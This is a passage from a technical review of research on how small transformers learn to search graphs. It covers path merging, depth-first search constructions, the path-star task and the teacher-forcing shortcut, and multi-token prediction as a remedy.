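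The network also had only one task to learn, so it could use all its layers for that task. Each layer used for something else would shorten the longest possible climb by one level. A network that also had to solve other problems in the same notation might need its first layers to identify the problem, or it might start climbing at once and discard the result if the problem was a different one. As other tasks took up more of its weights, it could first lose the ability to make the longest climbs, or it could keep that ability and make more mistakes. Testing these possibilities would help researchers decide which layers of a large language model to search for similar repeated steps.

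Brinkmann and colleagues suspect that transformers tend to learn highly parallel strategies for search and planning, but they leave open whether large language models use the same mechanisms. If these models do, they could work on several partial plans at unimportant tokens and merge them in their last layers, and none of this would appear in their written reasoning.

Trees also make the climb unusually simple, because only one path leads from the goal back to the root. Sheshadri and colleagues trained a second network, with four heads per layer, on graphs where every node can be reached from every other and there may be several routes to the goal. Similar heads in its first three layers copy the goal, find the edges that lead to it and then find the edges one step further back, but this network has to keep track of more than one path.

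## Graphs with several routes: reachable sets and backtracking

Climbing works only when each node has a single parent. Suppose a graph contains only the edges (1,2), (2,5) and (3,5), with node 1 still the root and node 5 still the goal. A network that writes one node at a time has to choose between nodes 2 and 3.

If it chooses node 3, it reaches a dead end, because no edge leads to node 3. It then has to go back to node 5 and remember that it has already tried node 3, or it may make the same choice again. If the graph also had the edge (5,3), node 5 would be node 3's parent, and the climb could alternate between nodes 5 and 3 forever. Searching down from the root has the same problems, since reversing every edge and swapping the root with the goal turns one search into the other.

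A record of visited nodes also saves work in graphs without cycles. Suppose node 1 has two children that share a single child, and this pattern repeats from each shared child until it has occurred ten times. The graph has 31 nodes but 1,024 routes from top to bottom. A search without a record might follow all of them, while a search that explores each node once takes at most 60 moves, including the moves back.

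When a graph has several routes, a network can follow them all at once, or follow one at a time and back up when that route fails.

### Merging reachable sets

A network can follow all routes at once by storing a reachable set at every node. This set lists the nodes within a certain number of steps. In each layer, a node attends to another node at the edge of its set and adds that node's set to its own. Saparov and colleagues call this path merging.

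On the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 7 → 8, the set at node 1 grows as follows.

| Layer | Node 1 copies from | Set at that node | Set at node 1 afterwards | Edges covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Node 2 | {2} | {1, 2} | 1 |
| 2 | Node 2 | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} | 2 |
| 3 | Node 3 | {3, 4, 5} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} | 4 |
| 4 | Node 5 | {5, 6, 7, 8} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8} | 7 |

Node 1's set includes node 8 after four layers, while climbing one edge per layer would take seven. The distance covered can double in each layer because all the other sets grow at the same time. On a longer chain, the set would span eight edges after the fourth layer and sixteen after the fifth.

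The sets in this example don't quite double because the two that merge always share a node. If node 1 instead copied from the node just beyond its set, {1, 2} and {3, 4} would merge into {1, 2, 3, 4}, and node 1's set would include node 8 after three layers. Saparov and colleagues count both versions as path merging.

At a node with several children, the network can now pick any child whose set contains the goal. The set at a dead end never contains the goal, and a cycle only adds nodes that the set already includes. The sets can also list the nodes from which a given node is reachable. Brinkmann and colleagues' network merges partial paths too, but only in its last layers, after each position has climbed one edge at a time.

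### Which graphs teach a network to search

In experiments published in December 2024, Saparov and colleagues trained small transformers on directed graphs without cycles to predict the next node on a path from the root to the goal. The main network had six layers with one attention head each and no causal mask. They trained it on 883 million examples, with up to 41 nodes per graph.

They measured the difficulty of an example by its lookahead:

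$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}$$

Here $|P|$ is the length of the path to the goal, and the $S_i$ are the other paths that start at the root. The network can determine its first step by following either the right branch to the goal or every wrong branch to its end. On the example tree with goal 5, both take two steps, so $L = 2$.

They compared three ways of generating the training graphs.

| Distribution | Graphs | Lookahead |
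|---|---|---|
| Naive | Each node gets one to four random parents among the earlier nodes | Usually 1 or 2, almost never above 6 |
| Star | Several chains of equal length start at the root, and the goal is at the end of one | Evenly spread |
| Balanced | One chain leads to the goal, others at least as long lead elsewhere, and further nodes attach at random | Evenly spread |

In a graph made only of chains that start at the root, the root would be the only node without a parent. To remove clues like this, the balanced graphs have random additions, including a chain that leads into the root and some nodes with many parents or children.

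The network trained on naive graphs did poorly at larger lookaheads, even at values such as 5 that occurred in its training data, because it had seen too few of those examples. The network trained on star graphs did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive graphs. The network trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three graph types. When its training examples stopped at a lookahead of 12, it could still solve graphs with lookaheads of 13 and 14, but no larger.

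Replacing each edge with a sentence such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus" made little difference to training. The words still had no meaning outside the task, so this tests a change of notation more than reasoning in ordinary language.

### Reconstructing the computation

Saparov and colleagues also developed a method for working out which attention steps a network uses on a given input. It has five steps:

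1. Run the network and record its internal vectors, attention weights and output.
2. Set each of the last position's attention weights in the last layer to zero, then to a large value. Keep the ones where either change clearly lowers the score of the network's answer.
3. Do the same in the earlier layers, and keep the weights that affect either the answer or the attention steps kept in the last layer.
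4. Replace each node name in the input and remove each position encoding, one at a time, to find out which of them the queries and keys depend on.
5. Starting from the first layer, keep only the attention steps whose required information has arrived through earlier ones, and drop any that have no route to the output.

They then checked whether the remaining steps formed path merges. An input counted as explained if an unbroken series of merges carried every path node from its place in the input to the last position. In tests on 2,000 graphs, almost all inputs were explained for the networks that had learned the task, but not for a network with random weights.

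This is good evidence that information travels by path merging, but weaker evidence that the network uses no other method, because the analysis discards steps that don't fit the expected pattern. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that other algorithms or heuristics may operate at the same time on some examples.

In the network trained on lookaheads up to 20, the merges ran backward from the goal. In the first two layers, each node on the path mostly copied from the node one step before it. In the third layer it copied from two steps before, and in the fourth from four steps before. This is the same pattern as in the eight-node chain. In the network trained on lookaheads up to 12, two of the first four layers appeared to work backward and the other two forward. Saparov and colleagues suggest that the direction may depend on the random starting weights.

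The networks often merged smaller sets than they could have. They had more layers than their training graphs required, so they did not need to merge the largest sets available. This may also explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed on lookaheads slightly above 12.

### Larger graphs, larger networks and written steps

Training became less reliable as the graphs grew. In one set of runs, Saparov and colleagues trained the same eight-layer network, with a width of 16, on 236 million examples, using 14 random starting points for each graph size. The share of runs that reached 99.5% accuracy on the training distribution fell to nearly zero for the largest graphs.

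Making the network larger did not solve this. On graphs with up to 31 nodes, larger networks reached an early plateau sooner, but size had no clear relation to how much training they needed to get past it. Networks with a causal mask and rotary position encodings, a design closer to that of current language models, had the same difficulty.

Saparov and colleagues then gave the network a record of earlier steps, as a chain of thought would. In one version, the input included the nodes that a depth-first search had visited so far, and the network had to predict the next one. A network with three layers could learn this at every graph size they tried, but learning still became harder on larger graphs. Bigger networks needed fewer examples but more computation for each one, so the total computation for training did not fall.

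Another version split each step into two tasks. The network first selected a visited node that still had an unvisited child, and then named one such child. On large graphs it did well at selecting the node but poorly at naming the child. Larger networks did not learn this more easily either.

Saparov and colleagues concluded that future transformers would not learn to search from standard training, though they said that much larger models, a curriculum or looped networks might succeed. That forecast goes far beyond their evidence, which comes from small networks trained from scratch on one task in 2024 and doesn't show what a large pretrained model can do.

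### Training graphs within reach

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains one way that the wrong training graphs can lead a network to learn a shortcut. The graphs are undirected, and the network only has to decide which pairs of nodes are connected. The proofs use a simplified transformer that appends each layer's output to its vectors instead of adding it to them.

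An $L$-layer network of this kind can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ edges apart. If its weights are nonnegative, it can't solve every graph with distances of $3^L + 1$. The distance triples in each layer, while path merging only doubles it. To see why, let $A$ be the matrix with a 1 wherever two nodes are neighbors and also along the diagonal. The input is $h = [I, A]$. With identity weights and leaving out a constant factor, attention computes

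$$h h^\top h = [\,I + A^2,\ A + A^3\,]$$

and $A^3$ has a positive entry for every pair of nodes up to three edges apart. The attention score already connects nodes at distance two, because they share a neighbor, and the value adds another edge.

A standard two-layer transformer trained on random 20-node graphs got almost all new graphs of the same kind right, but it failed on nearly every graph made of two separate ten-node chains. Nodes in these chains are at most nine edges apart, which is within the two-layer limit of $3^2$ edges. Ye and colleagues attribute the failure to a shortcut that predicts a connection whenever both nodes have many neighbors. When a training graph contains connected nodes more than nine edges apart, a two-layer network can't find the connection by following edges. The shortcut can still give the right answer, so training strengthens it.

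The same kind of network succeeded on the chains when trained without the longer-distance graphs. A small share of such graphs in the training data did no harm, but removing too many graphs did. A one-layer network trained only on distances up to two did not generalize to longer chains, although it could in principle have covered three edges. The theory of training assumes nonnegative weights that treat all nodes alike, but the experiments with standard transformers don't impose this restriction.

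A lack of layers probably doesn't explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks failed on larger graphs. Eight layers of path merging could cover 128 edges, and a path in a 41-node graph has at most 40.

### A vector that holds many nodes

Path merging keeps a set at every node within a single pass. The construction of Zhu and colleagues instead grows a single set from one pass to the next. Their network keeps this set in its output vector and appends that vector to the input without picking a token, a method called continuous thought.

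Take a graph with the edges (1,2), (1,3), (2,4), (3,5) and (4,1), root 1 and goal 5. Node 4 is a dead end in practice, because its only edge leads back to the root. If $u_v$ is the vector for node $v$, the first three vectors are

$$t_0 = u_1, \qquad t_1 = \frac{u_1+u_2+u_3}{\sqrt 3}, \qquad t_2 = \frac{u_1+u_2+u_3+u_4+u_5}{\sqrt 5}$$

At each step, the second layer attends to every edge that starts at a node in the current vector and adds the node at the edge's other end. After $c$ steps of this forward chaining, in the older sense of the term, the vector holds every node reachable from the root within $c$ steps.

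Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer network can use this method to decide which of two candidate nodes is reachable. It needs as many steps as the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest distances between its nodes. They compare this with the best result then known for transformers with a fixed number of layers that write out their steps, an upper limit on the order of $n^2$ steps for a graph with $n$ nodes. Nobody had shown that so many written steps were necessary, and the depth-first search that Ma and Sojoudi later constructed takes at most $2n - 2$.

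In experiments with questions that take three or four steps, a two-layer network with continuous thoughts was almost always right. Networks of the same size solved about 75% of the questions, whether they used written steps or none, and a 12-layer network with written steps solved 83%. Guessing would give 50%.

The construction weights all nodes equally, but the trained network gave more weight to the frontier, the nodes it had just reached, and most to the frontier nodes on the way to the answer. At the second step, for instance, the average attention score was 0.03 for edges starting at unreachable nodes, 1.00 for those starting at the frontier and 1.72 for those on the best route.

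It is surprising that the network learned to keep several nodes at all, because its training examples showed only one correct path. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, explain this with a single number $\mu$, which measures how strongly the current vector attends to edges that start at nodes it already holds. In their simplified model, training changes it according to

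$$\dot\mu \propto d - F(\mu)$$

where $d$ is the number of edges that lead from the current set to the correct next node. The function $F$ averages this number over the nodes, weighted by the probabilities that the network gives them. It rises with $\mu$ towards the number of the node with the most such edges. If another node has more of these edges than the correct one, $\mu$ stops growing at a finite value. The network then favors the nodes it can reach next, but not so strongly that the one with the most incoming edges crowds out the rest.

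In a trained network, the corresponding difference in attention scores leveled off at around 60 during the first stage of training. The difference kept growing, as the theory predicts, when the training objective rewarded every reachable node equally. The analysis covers only the second layer and assumes that the first layer already copies the ends of each edge.

### Depth-first search with two heads

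Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer transformer follows one route at a time, by depth-first search.

The first layer, which does the copying, supplies the edges and a record of the moves so far. The second layer has a forward head, which looks for an unvisited child, and a backtracking head, which looks for the node from which the search first came. For any node $v$ other than the current one, they compute

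$$F_v = c_1(e_v - m_v), \qquad B_v = c_2(r_v - l_v)$$

In the forward head, $e_v$ is 1 if an edge leads from the current node to $v$ and 0 otherwise, and $m_v$ is the number of times $v$ appears in the written steps. An unvisited child gets $c_1$, while a visited child gets at most 0 because its earlier appearances cancel the edge's contribution.

In the backtracking head, $r_v$ counts the written moves from $v$ to the current node, and $l_v$ counts the moves from the current node to $v$. If the search went down to a child and came back, the two moves cancel. The move that first brought the search to the current node has not yet been reversed, so only the node it came from gets $c_2$.

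The network sets negative values to zero and adds the two results. Since $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$, it backs up only when no child is unvisited. With $c_1 = 2$ and $c_2 = 1$, if the search happens to try node 2 first, it goes through the five-node graph above as follows.

| Written so far | Node 1 | Node 2 | Node 3 | Node 4 | Node 5 | Next node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
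| 1, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| 1, 2, 4, 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

At node 4, a search that kept no record of visited nodes would follow the edge (4,1) and go around the cycle. In this network, the forward head adds 2 for that edge and subtracts 2 because node 1 is already in the written steps, for a total of 0. Only the backtracking head gives a positive value, so the network returns to node 2.

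When the search returns to node 2, the move down to node 4 and the move back cancel, which leaves node 1 as the only candidate. At node 1, the forward head cancels node 2 but not node 3, so the search takes the branch through node 3. It reaches the goal after six moves, although the shortest path has two edges.

The first layer's copies are slightly weaker than the originals, so the scores are not exactly 2, 1 and 0. Ma and Sojoudi show that the scores keep the same order as long as the share of misdirected attention is small enough. With these values of $c_1$ and $c_2$, and just under one eighth of the attention misdirected, an unvisited child still scores at least 1.5, the node to return to scores between 0.75 and 1, and no other node scores above 0.25.

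None of these scores depends on the goal. The goal determines only when the search stops, so the network explores in the same way whether the goal is nearby or unreachable. If the network returns to the root and every child there has been visited, no path to the goal exists.

Dutta and colleagues follow the same rule with hard attention. Their network carries a record of visited nodes from one written vector to the next, while Ma and Sojoudi's recounts the visits at every step. They also construct a network for Dijkstra's algorithm, which always continues from the unvisited node closest to the root. The network keeps a list of the shortest distances found so far, and one attention operation picks the smallest. If all edges have the same length, the algorithm becomes breadth-first search, which finds shortest paths but does not follow one branch to its end before trying another.

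### Looking further ahead

Ma and Sojoudi combine depth-first search with path merging to let the goal influence the choice of branch. For every $k \geq 3$, they construct a $k$-layer transformer that looks ahead by

$$L = 1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps. The first two layers assemble the edges and each node's children and compute the two scores for ordinary depth-first search. Each of the next $k - 3$ layers doubles the range of the reachable sets. The last layer checks which unvisited children have the goal within $L - 1$ steps and moves to the first of them in a fixed order. If there are none, the network continues with ordinary depth-first search. The construction has no causal mask, because an edge may need information from another edge later in the list.

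With three layers, $L = 2$. At the root of the five-node graph, the network detects that node 3, but not node 2, is one step from the goal, so it goes to node 3 and then to node 5, which takes two moves instead of six. Four layers give $L = 3$, five give $L = 5$, and ten give $L = 129$.

The numbers inside the network also become longer, because its sets store how many ways there are to reach each node, not just whether it is reachable, and these counts can grow very quickly. Ma and Sojoudi estimate that the number of bits per entry is proportional to $2^{k-3}$ times the logarithm of the number of nodes. The exponential gain in range comes with an exponential increase in precision, at least in this construction.

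Looking further ahead does not guarantee a shorter search, because the network tests only whether the goal is within range, not how far away it is. Ma and Sojoudi give an example with the edges $u \to v$, $u \to g$ and $v \to g$, where $g$ is the goal. With $L = 2$, both $v$ and $g$ pass the test at $u$. If $v$ comes first in the fixed order, the network takes two moves instead of one.

A longer range can even make the search take more moves. Suppose the edges are $u \to v$, $v \to u$ and $u \to g$, and $v$ again comes first. At $L = 2$, only $g$ passes the test, and the network reaches it in one move. With the extra layer at $L = 3$, $v$ also passes, because the distances include routes through already visited nodes, and $v$ is two steps from $g$ through $u$. The network then takes three moves, first to $v$, then back to $u$ because $v$ has no unvisited child, and finally to $g$.

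Ma and Sojoudi also calculate what a better rule could guarantee. It would always choose the child with the shortest remaining route through unvisited nodes, if that route were within range. On graphs with $n$ reachable nodes, where $n \geq L + 2$, the shortest distance divided by the number of moves would then be at least

$$\frac{L+1}{2n-L-3}$$

With 20 nodes and $L = 5$, this is 6/32. In the worst case, the goal is six steps away, just out of range, and the search tries a long dead-end chain first, so the network would need 32 moves to reach it. But this guarantee applies only to the better rule, and Ma and Sojoudi do not show that their transformer implements that rule.

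### Learning the search from one graph

Ma and Sojoudi also prove that training can produce the two-layer search, without the look-ahead. They fix the first layer, along with the second layer's value and output matrices, and train only the matrices that determine the second layer's attention scores. The network still has to learn which edges and written steps to attend to, and how to rank going forward above going back.

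All the training examples come from a single graph, or skeleton, with its node names shuffled in every possible way. A chain of three nodes leads to a central node with $K$ children, all leaves. The training steps go to the central node, visit each leaf and return to the central node after each one, and then go back up one node. The target has no edges, so no example reaches it.

One skeleton is enough because shuffling the names makes the nodes interchangeable during training. With suitable starting values, each matrix therefore has only two distinct entries throughout training, one for matching nodes and one for different nodes, so eight numbers describe everything the network learns. The network learns to go forward, cancel visited nodes and back up because visiting the leaves requires all three.

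The forward head's scores grow like $2 \log t$ with training time $t$, and the backtracking head's grow like $\log t$. An unvisited child therefore scores about $\log t$ higher than the node the model would backtrack to. Softmax turns this margin into odds proportional to $t$, so the probability of backtracking too early falls like $1/t$. When there is no unvisited child, the node to backtrack to outscores all the others by a similar margin.

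The theorem covers every directed graph with the same number of nodes $N$ and every correct search up to that point. The loss, which measures how much probability goes to wrong moves, falls at least as fast as

$$t^{-(N-1)/N}$$

up to a constant. This is slightly slower than $1/t$ because of moves back to the root, which never occur in the training steps.

The measured rates agree closely with the theory. With $N = 16$ and $K = 8$, the growth rates in full training were 1.97 and 2.00 for the forward head (predicted 2) and 0.99 for the backtracking head (predicted 1). Ma and Sojoudi also tracked the eight numbers over a much longer training time and tested the resulting network on 64,325 search states from 300 random graphs. The loss fell with an exponent of −1.000 for forward moves and for moves back to nodes other than the root. For moves back to the root, the exponent was −0.9375, exactly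 the predicted −15/16.

The network took about 500 times as long to get a state right when the current node had both an unvisited child and an edge back to the node the search came from. The trained forward head adds slightly more for that edge than it subtracts for the earlier visit. This excess adds to the backtracking score, so the network backs up too soon until the unvisited child's lead has grown large enough.

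The result depends on the prepared setting. The starting values must lie slightly to one side of a symmetric point, because otherwise the backtracking head may never become active. The trained matrices also have a row and a column for each node name, so the theorem doesn't extend to graphs with more nodes than the training graph. Saparov and colleagues' networks also had to learn the copying layer, and had to learn from random graphs, so their difficulty with larger graphs is compatible with the theorem.

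## Why training on root-to-goal answers can miss the backward solution

Tracing a path from the goal up to the root of a tree takes no search, but a network can fail to learn this method if its training answers run from the root to the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) demonstrated this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* using the path-star graph, a very simple kind of tree.

A path-star graph consists of several chains of equal length that all start at the root. The goal is the last node of one chain. This example has two chains of four nodes each, counting the root, and the goal is node 7:

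```
      1
     / \
    2   3
    |   |
    4   5
    |   |
    6   7
```

The network receives the edges in random order, followed by the root and the goal, and has to output the path 1, 3, 5, 7. Node names change from graph to graph, so the network can't memorize which nodes are connected.

Only the first step down from the root requires a choice, and the network can't tell whether node 2 or node 3 is correct until it has followed one of the chains to its end. Going up from the goal, two look-ups lead from 7 to 5 and then to 3. The backward solution is to trace this upward path inside the network first, then write it in reverse. A network that picks one of $d$ chains at random and follows it is right with probability $1/d$.

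### What the correct earlier nodes give away

Language models usually train with teacher forcing. If $v_0$ is the root and $v_1, \dots, v_{l-1}$ are the nodes after it, the loss for one graph $G$ is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{l-1} \log P(v_i \mid G, v_0, \dots, v_{i-1})$$

Each term supplies all the correct nodes before $v_i$, which makes the prediction trivial from $v_2$ onwards. The previous node has only one child, so the network can find the edge that starts there and copy its other end without using the goal. After 3, for instance, it finds the edge (3,5) and writes 5.

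Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was reacting to involuntary cues from its trainer. More data doesn't discourage the shortcut, because the shortcut gives the right answer on every training graph.

Once the shortcut predicts the later nodes correctly, their loss terms are close to zero and the network learns almost nothing more from them. Without the shortcut, the network could have learned the climb from these nodes in stages, since node 5 is one look-up from the goal and node 3 is two. Only the first node still provides a substantial training signal, and predicting it requires the whole climb at once.

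Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that learning from this node alone takes exponential time. Suppose each step of the climb is one of $|C|$ candidate operations, such as "find the current node in the edge list and copy the token $k$ places before it", with a different candidate for each $k$. One wrong step leads to an arbitrary place in the graph, and later steps can't correct the error. A procedure with all but one step right therefore has no lower loss than one with every step wrong, so the learner has to search through about $|C|^s$ procedures for a climb of $s$ steps. With ten candidates, that is 1,000 procedures for chains of five nodes, where the first node is three look-ups from the goal, and $10^{18}$ for chains of 20.

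The argument depends on several assumptions, and Bachmann and Nagarajan list cases where these assumptions fail. Every step of the climb is the same operation, so a learner inclined to repeat one operation has only $|C|$ procedures to try. Earlier training on worked paths could also help, and in chains of three nodes the first node is simply the goal's parent. They also concede that a parallel method might avoid the long sequence. Path merging is one such method. By a rough calculation, it covers 18 edges in five merges, so a blind search with ten candidates per merge would involve only $10^5$ procedures. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe their argument as conceptual and empirical, without a formal proof.

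### Accuracy no better than guessing

They tested it on three models: GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer trained from scratch; GPT-2 large, a 36-layer language model pretrained on text; and Mamba, a recurrent network without attention. Each trained on 200,000 graphs with node names drawn from a set of 100. The test graphs had the same number of chains as the training graphs, and the chains were the same length.

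The table shows the share of complete paths that were right. The ranges in the second and third columns of results cover all three models.

| Chains × nodes per chain | Guessing | Root to goal | Goal to root | Correct nodes hidden, GPT-2 large | Correct nodes hidden, GPT-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 5 | 50% | 48.5–49.8% | 98.5–99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 × 20 | 50% | 48.7–49.2% | 96.2–99.9% | 0% | 0% |
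| 5 × 5 | 20% | 19.1–20.2% | 99.1–100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 10 × 5 | 10% | 8.1–10.3% | 99.5–99.8% | 97.8% | 0% |
| 20 × 5 | 5% | 0–3.5% | 0–99.9% | 0% | 0% |

With up to ten chains, root-to-goal accuracy is close to $1/d$. The results for 20 chains are harder to interpret because GPT-Mini and Mamba scored 0% in both directions. That is worse than guessing, so they hadn't even learned to follow edges.

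The models had clearly learned the shortcut. When Bachmann and Nagarajan gave the models a random child of the root as the first node, they followed its chain to the end at least 95.9% of the time on graphs with up to ten chains, whether or not that chain led to the goal.

The goal-to-root column shows that the climb is easy to learn when the network can write out each step. Yang and colleagues' forward reasoning task also avoids the hard first node, because its answers contain the climb from goal to root before the path back down.

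In the last two columns, identical dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier nodes, so there was nothing to copy from. GPT-2 large then solved most of the graphs with five nodes per chain. On graphs with five chains of five nodes, it learned the nodes nearest the goal earliest and the first node last, as expected if a network learns the climb in stages. But GPT-Mini solved only the smallest graphs, and Mamba solved none. In most of these failures, the model did not fit even the training data. Removing the shortcut can help, but it also makes the task much harder at every position.

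Another experiment trained GPT-2 large to predict only the first node. Its accuracy was 50.2% with two chains of five nodes and 10.4% with ten chains, again no better than guessing. The model had no path to copy, so the shortcut can't have interfered. This supports the claim that the shortcut does harm by preventing the later nodes from helping the model learn the first one. The central difficulty is therefore predicting the first node.

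### Is teacher forcing to blame?

*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models* (Frydenlund, 2024) reproduced these failures with smaller transformers, two million graphs and 11 training runs per setting. Networks with a causal mask, which most language models use, never learned the task from shuffled edges. They could learn it when each chain's edges stayed together in the list, but a network can then find the first node by position, because it is always the same number of places before the goal.

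Frydenlund also trained an encoder-decoder transformer with teacher forcing. Its encoder processes the graph without a mask, and its decoder then writes the path. This model failed at first too. Two chains of five nodes with 100 possible names allow about $10^{18}$ combinations of graph and goal, so the training data almost never contains the same graph with two different goals. The network can fit this data through accidental patterns in the rest of the graph. Frydenlund therefore added copies of each graph with other goals. The model then learned the task in one of 11 runs with two chains, and in up to five of 11 with three.

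That success rate is low, but it shows that teacher forcing doesn't make learning impossible. A larger network with no mask, trained to fill in hidden nodes, succeeded in 43 of 44 runs. Frydenlund also proved that a transformer with a causal mask can represent a solution. That solution needs separate rules for edges that come before the edge they connect to and edges that come after it, which may be one reason it is hard to learn.

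Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, then found several ways to teach the task to networks with a causal mask. These had eight layers and trained on 100 million newly generated graphs, with the goal given before the edges and only as many names as nodes. Standard training still failed under these conditions. Each of the following changes made small graphs learnable:

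- hiding some of the correct earlier nodes, or replacing them with random ones
- training each position to predict all the later nodes on the path
- giving any node on the correct chain as the goal
- mixing chains of different lengths
- training on trees with side branches.

Changing the goal or the length leaves the shortcut fully available, so avoiding the shortcut can't be essential. Frydenlund argues that all these changes give the network easier versions of the same climb. If the input names node 5 as the goal instead of node 7, the first node is one look-up away instead of two. Once the network has learned the short climb, it only has to extend it by one step. This removes the all-or-nothing loss that the exponential argument depends on.

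Frydenlund trained networks to list the first and last node of every chain, in pairs, before writing the path. The networks found the right nodes and sorted one end of the pairs correctly, but usually couldn't match the two ends. Only four of 80 runs solved the task. Matching the ends doesn't require choosing between chains, so the hard part seems to be following a chain within a single pass.

None of these methods worked well on larger graphs. They were also sensitive to the setup. Varying the goal worked in only three of 20 runs with the setup from the original experiments, which used a fixed set of training graphs, 100 names and the goal after the edges.

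With enough data, transformers can also learn the task. Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, trained ordinary left-to-right transformers on a stream of new path-star graphs until more than 95% of paths were right. The number of examples needed rose steeply with graph size, and they stopped training at 50 million examples if a network had not succeeded by then. Their loss also covered the text of the graph, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan had trained only on the path. Trainin and colleagues found this extra loss critical for left-to-right networks. One possible reason is that most nodes appear in two edges, so predicting the edge list may teach a network to match edges that share a node.

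### Why the six-layer network learned its trees

Brinkmann and colleagues also trained their network on root-to-goal answers, supplying the correct earlier nodes, and it got nearly every path right. The amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

| | Path-star graphs | Trees of the six-layer network |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200,000 | 150,000 |
| Correct earlier nodes supplied | Yes | Yes |
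| Choices on the path | Only at the root | At every node with two children |
| Path length | Fixed within an experiment | Varies |
| Possible names | 100 | 16 |

In a tree that branches along the path, the network has to use the goal to choose which edge to copy. On the seven-node tree with goal 5, the choice at node 2 only requires picking the child that matches the goal. In a deeper tree, each choice takes one more look-up than the one below it. A single answer therefore contains easy and hard versions of the same problem, and the correct earlier nodes don't reveal which child to choose. Trees with short paths add more easy examples.

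*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence that branching matters. With standard training, its networks stayed at 50% accuracy on path-star graphs with two chains, however much data they had. On binary trees that branch at every node along the correct path, the same training began to work, and accuracy rose with more data and larger networks.

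Networks trained on Frydenlund's trees with side branches could then solve path-star graphs, which supports the same conclusion. In these trees, each node on the path has at most two children, and the network has to write the branch without the goal before the branch that contains it. When it switches branches, there is no edge from the last node it wrote to the next one, so the shortcut fails there too. Trees with more branches, which the network could visit in several orders, mostly didn't help. Frydenlund suspects that the training targets for those trees taught the network to guess, because they gave several children equal probability.

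The role of path length is less certain. Mixed lengths helped Frydenlund's networks, and Saparov and colleagues also trained successfully on star graphs with a range of distances. But none of these experiments varied the properties of the six-layer network's trees one at a time, so it is an inference that branching and varied lengths made those trees learnable. The smaller number of names may also have contributed.

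### Predicting two nodes at once

In multi-token prediction, a network has several output heads, which are separate from its attention heads, and predicts the next $k$ tokens at each position instead of only one. Huang and colleagues used all the output heads in training but only the first to generate answers, so the network still produced one node at a time.

Predicting one extra node ($k = 2$) was enough for networks to reach 100% accuracy on two chains of five nodes, with 500,000 training graphs. At the root, the second output head must predict $v_2$ without being given $v_1$, so it can't copy the next edge. The node $v_2$ is also one step closer to the goal than $v_1$, which fits Frydenlund's account of easier versions of the same task.

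Huang and colleagues analyzed the smallest case mathematically, with two chains of three nodes. Suppose that the edges are (1,2), (2,4), (1,3) and (3,5), and that the goal comes before the root:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

The network has to output node 3 at position 10. Its two layers can do this with the same operations as the first two layers of the six-layer network. In the first layer, positions 8 and 10 copy from the position before them. Position 8 then also contains the parent, 3, and position 10 contains the goal, 5. In the second layer, position 10 attends to position 8, where node 5 appears in the edge list, and copies node 3. The weights also lower the score of position 9, which would otherwise match as well.

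Next-token training pushes the first layer away from this solution. At the start, the second layer spreads its attention evenly, so its output is the average of what the first layer has copied at each of the ten positions. The correct answer is always in the edge list and never at position 9, which holds the goal. The gradient therefore makes node 3 more likely by reducing attention to the previous position and increasing attention to positions further back.

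The second output head corrects this. It is trained to predict the node after next, which is the goal in such a short chain, and in the simplified model it reads directly from the first layer. The goal is always at position 9, so this part of the loss trains the first layer to copy from the previous position. Ordinary training of the second layer then finds the rest of the solution.

The proof treats these as separate stages, with the first layer frozen while the second learns. The result about next-token training covers only the direction of the first updates and doesn't prove that training can never recover. The obstacle here is that neither layer gets a useful signal until the other has learned its part. This differs from the obstacle Bachmann and Nagarajan described, which was discovering a long sequence of steps. Chains of three nodes have no such sequence, and Bachmann and Nagarajan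 expected them to be easy. Huang and colleagues found similar attention patterns in a standard eight-layer network trained on five chains of five nodes, but their theory doesn't cover that network.

The method also helped on tasks without graphs. On 3-SAT, where the network must find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5% with seven output heads. On Countdown, where it must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%. *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) examines how such a loss shapes what a simplified transformer stores about edges and reachable nodes. It also proposes inserting intermediate nodes as extra supervision.

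### Putting the future into the text, or writing in another order

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) changed the training text but left the network and the next-token objective almost unchanged. In some examples, they inserted a later part of the path after the root, between two special markers, so the answer 1, 3, 5, 7 could become 1, [5], 3, 5, 7. They never inserted the first node after the root, since that would give away the hard step.

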